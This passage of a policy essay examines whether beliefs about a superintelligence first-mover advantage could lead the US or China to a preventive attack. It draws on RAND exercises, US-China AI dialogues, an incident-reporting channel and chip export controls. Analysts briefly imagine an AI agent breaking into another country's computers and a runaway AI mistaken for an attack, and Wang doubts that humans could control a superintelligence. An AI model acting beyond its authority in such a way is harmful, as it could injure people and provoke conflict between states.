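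These mistakes led to arms races but not to preventive attacks. A false belief about superintelligence could be more dangerous, because a government that expected to lose everything at once might doubt that building more weapons would help and attack instead.

Mueller is fairly optimistic that great powers will avoid war. He notes that deterrence has usually worked, that leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks, and that the harm from a major war is obvious. He sees no reason why deterrence should fail more often in disputes over AI unless leaders believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, which look safer but can escalate. He also doubts that AI will correct poor judgement, since the leaders who started past wars were often clever and reasonably well informed.

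His advice that the leading state should not oversell AGI is hard to follow. He points out that the American government has a smaller voice on the subject than companies and individuals who benefit from getting investors excited. Warnings can raise expectations too. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed MAIM, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. An official in Beijing could read this warning as a forecast of what an American company is about to build.

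China's leaders may still see no reason to attack. Mueller suggests that they might follow closely behind the Americans, steal the research and put it to better use, but this makes sense only if they think they can keep up. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. That makes cooperation on AI harder, because neither side has accepted its place. It also makes a preventive attack less likely, since China has not concluded that its chances are about to collapse. If the gap became much wider and China could no longer steal what it needed, following would lose its appeal.

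### What people recommend in exercises

RAND tested how such beliefs affect advice by running the same scenario six times, in exercises described in *Infinite Potential*. Participants first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold it called AGI and wanted government support. They had to agree on a recommendation to the president, under the direction of a simulated national security adviser.

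According to RAND, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity favoured slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Participants who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

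None of this is a recommendation for war, since a government can counter a rival's AI programme with export controls or sabotage. But bypassing the usual procedures is still worrying, because they give other officials a chance to challenge a claim that AGI has arrived. Participants knew they needed a way to check such claims, and they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an advantage would last. The exercises cannot show how Chinese leaders would reason about the same news.

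RAND's 2026 work also includes a mathematical model by Root that simulates the rivalry. Root sets the players' payoffs, so the model can show what follows from a belief in decisive weapons but not whether either government holds that belief. Frelinger and Mueller argue that the belief itself is dangerous, because expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive the United States into an all-out race that threatened its own security.

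### What Washington and Beijing say and do

The US and Chinese governments now discuss AI with each other, mainly to avoid accidents and misunderstandings. They held their first dialogue on it during trade talks in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, they announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

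The White House's official statement announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the name does not mean that the governments are negotiating over machines far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

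Analysts who spoke to VOA expected the incident channel to cover problems such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need to agree on which ones to share. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it would do little about a deliberate bid for dominance, because the state making the bid would not report it.

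In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each side might learn something about the other's most capable systems from the exchange, but testing methods alone would not reveal what a secret project had built.

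Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to address AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might restrict it. Trump's position is not entirely clear, because Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he also said both leaders wanted regulations.

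On the same trip, the two leaders met with Vladimir Putin. According to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), the three issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. If all three believe this, none of them expects to be able to disarm the others. But the wording dates from a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and a government that hopes to become able to win a nuclear war could easily repeat it.

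Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The pledge goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons because it covers conventional war as well, but VOA notes that it appears in none of the written statements from the meeting. It also would not prevent either war in the claim, because in each of them a national leader decides to attack, and the AI only makes the attack possible or gives the leader a reason to fear waiting.

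Their competition over computer chips has continued throughout. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits could strain relations. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. If Chinese leaders agree with him, the limits could weaken their confidence that they can catch up, and that confidence is one of their main reasons not to attack.

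For now, neither the United States nor China acts as if it expects a decisive war soon. The United States still lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, under licence, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected to fight China over superintelligence. China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips, which suggests it is planning for a long competition.
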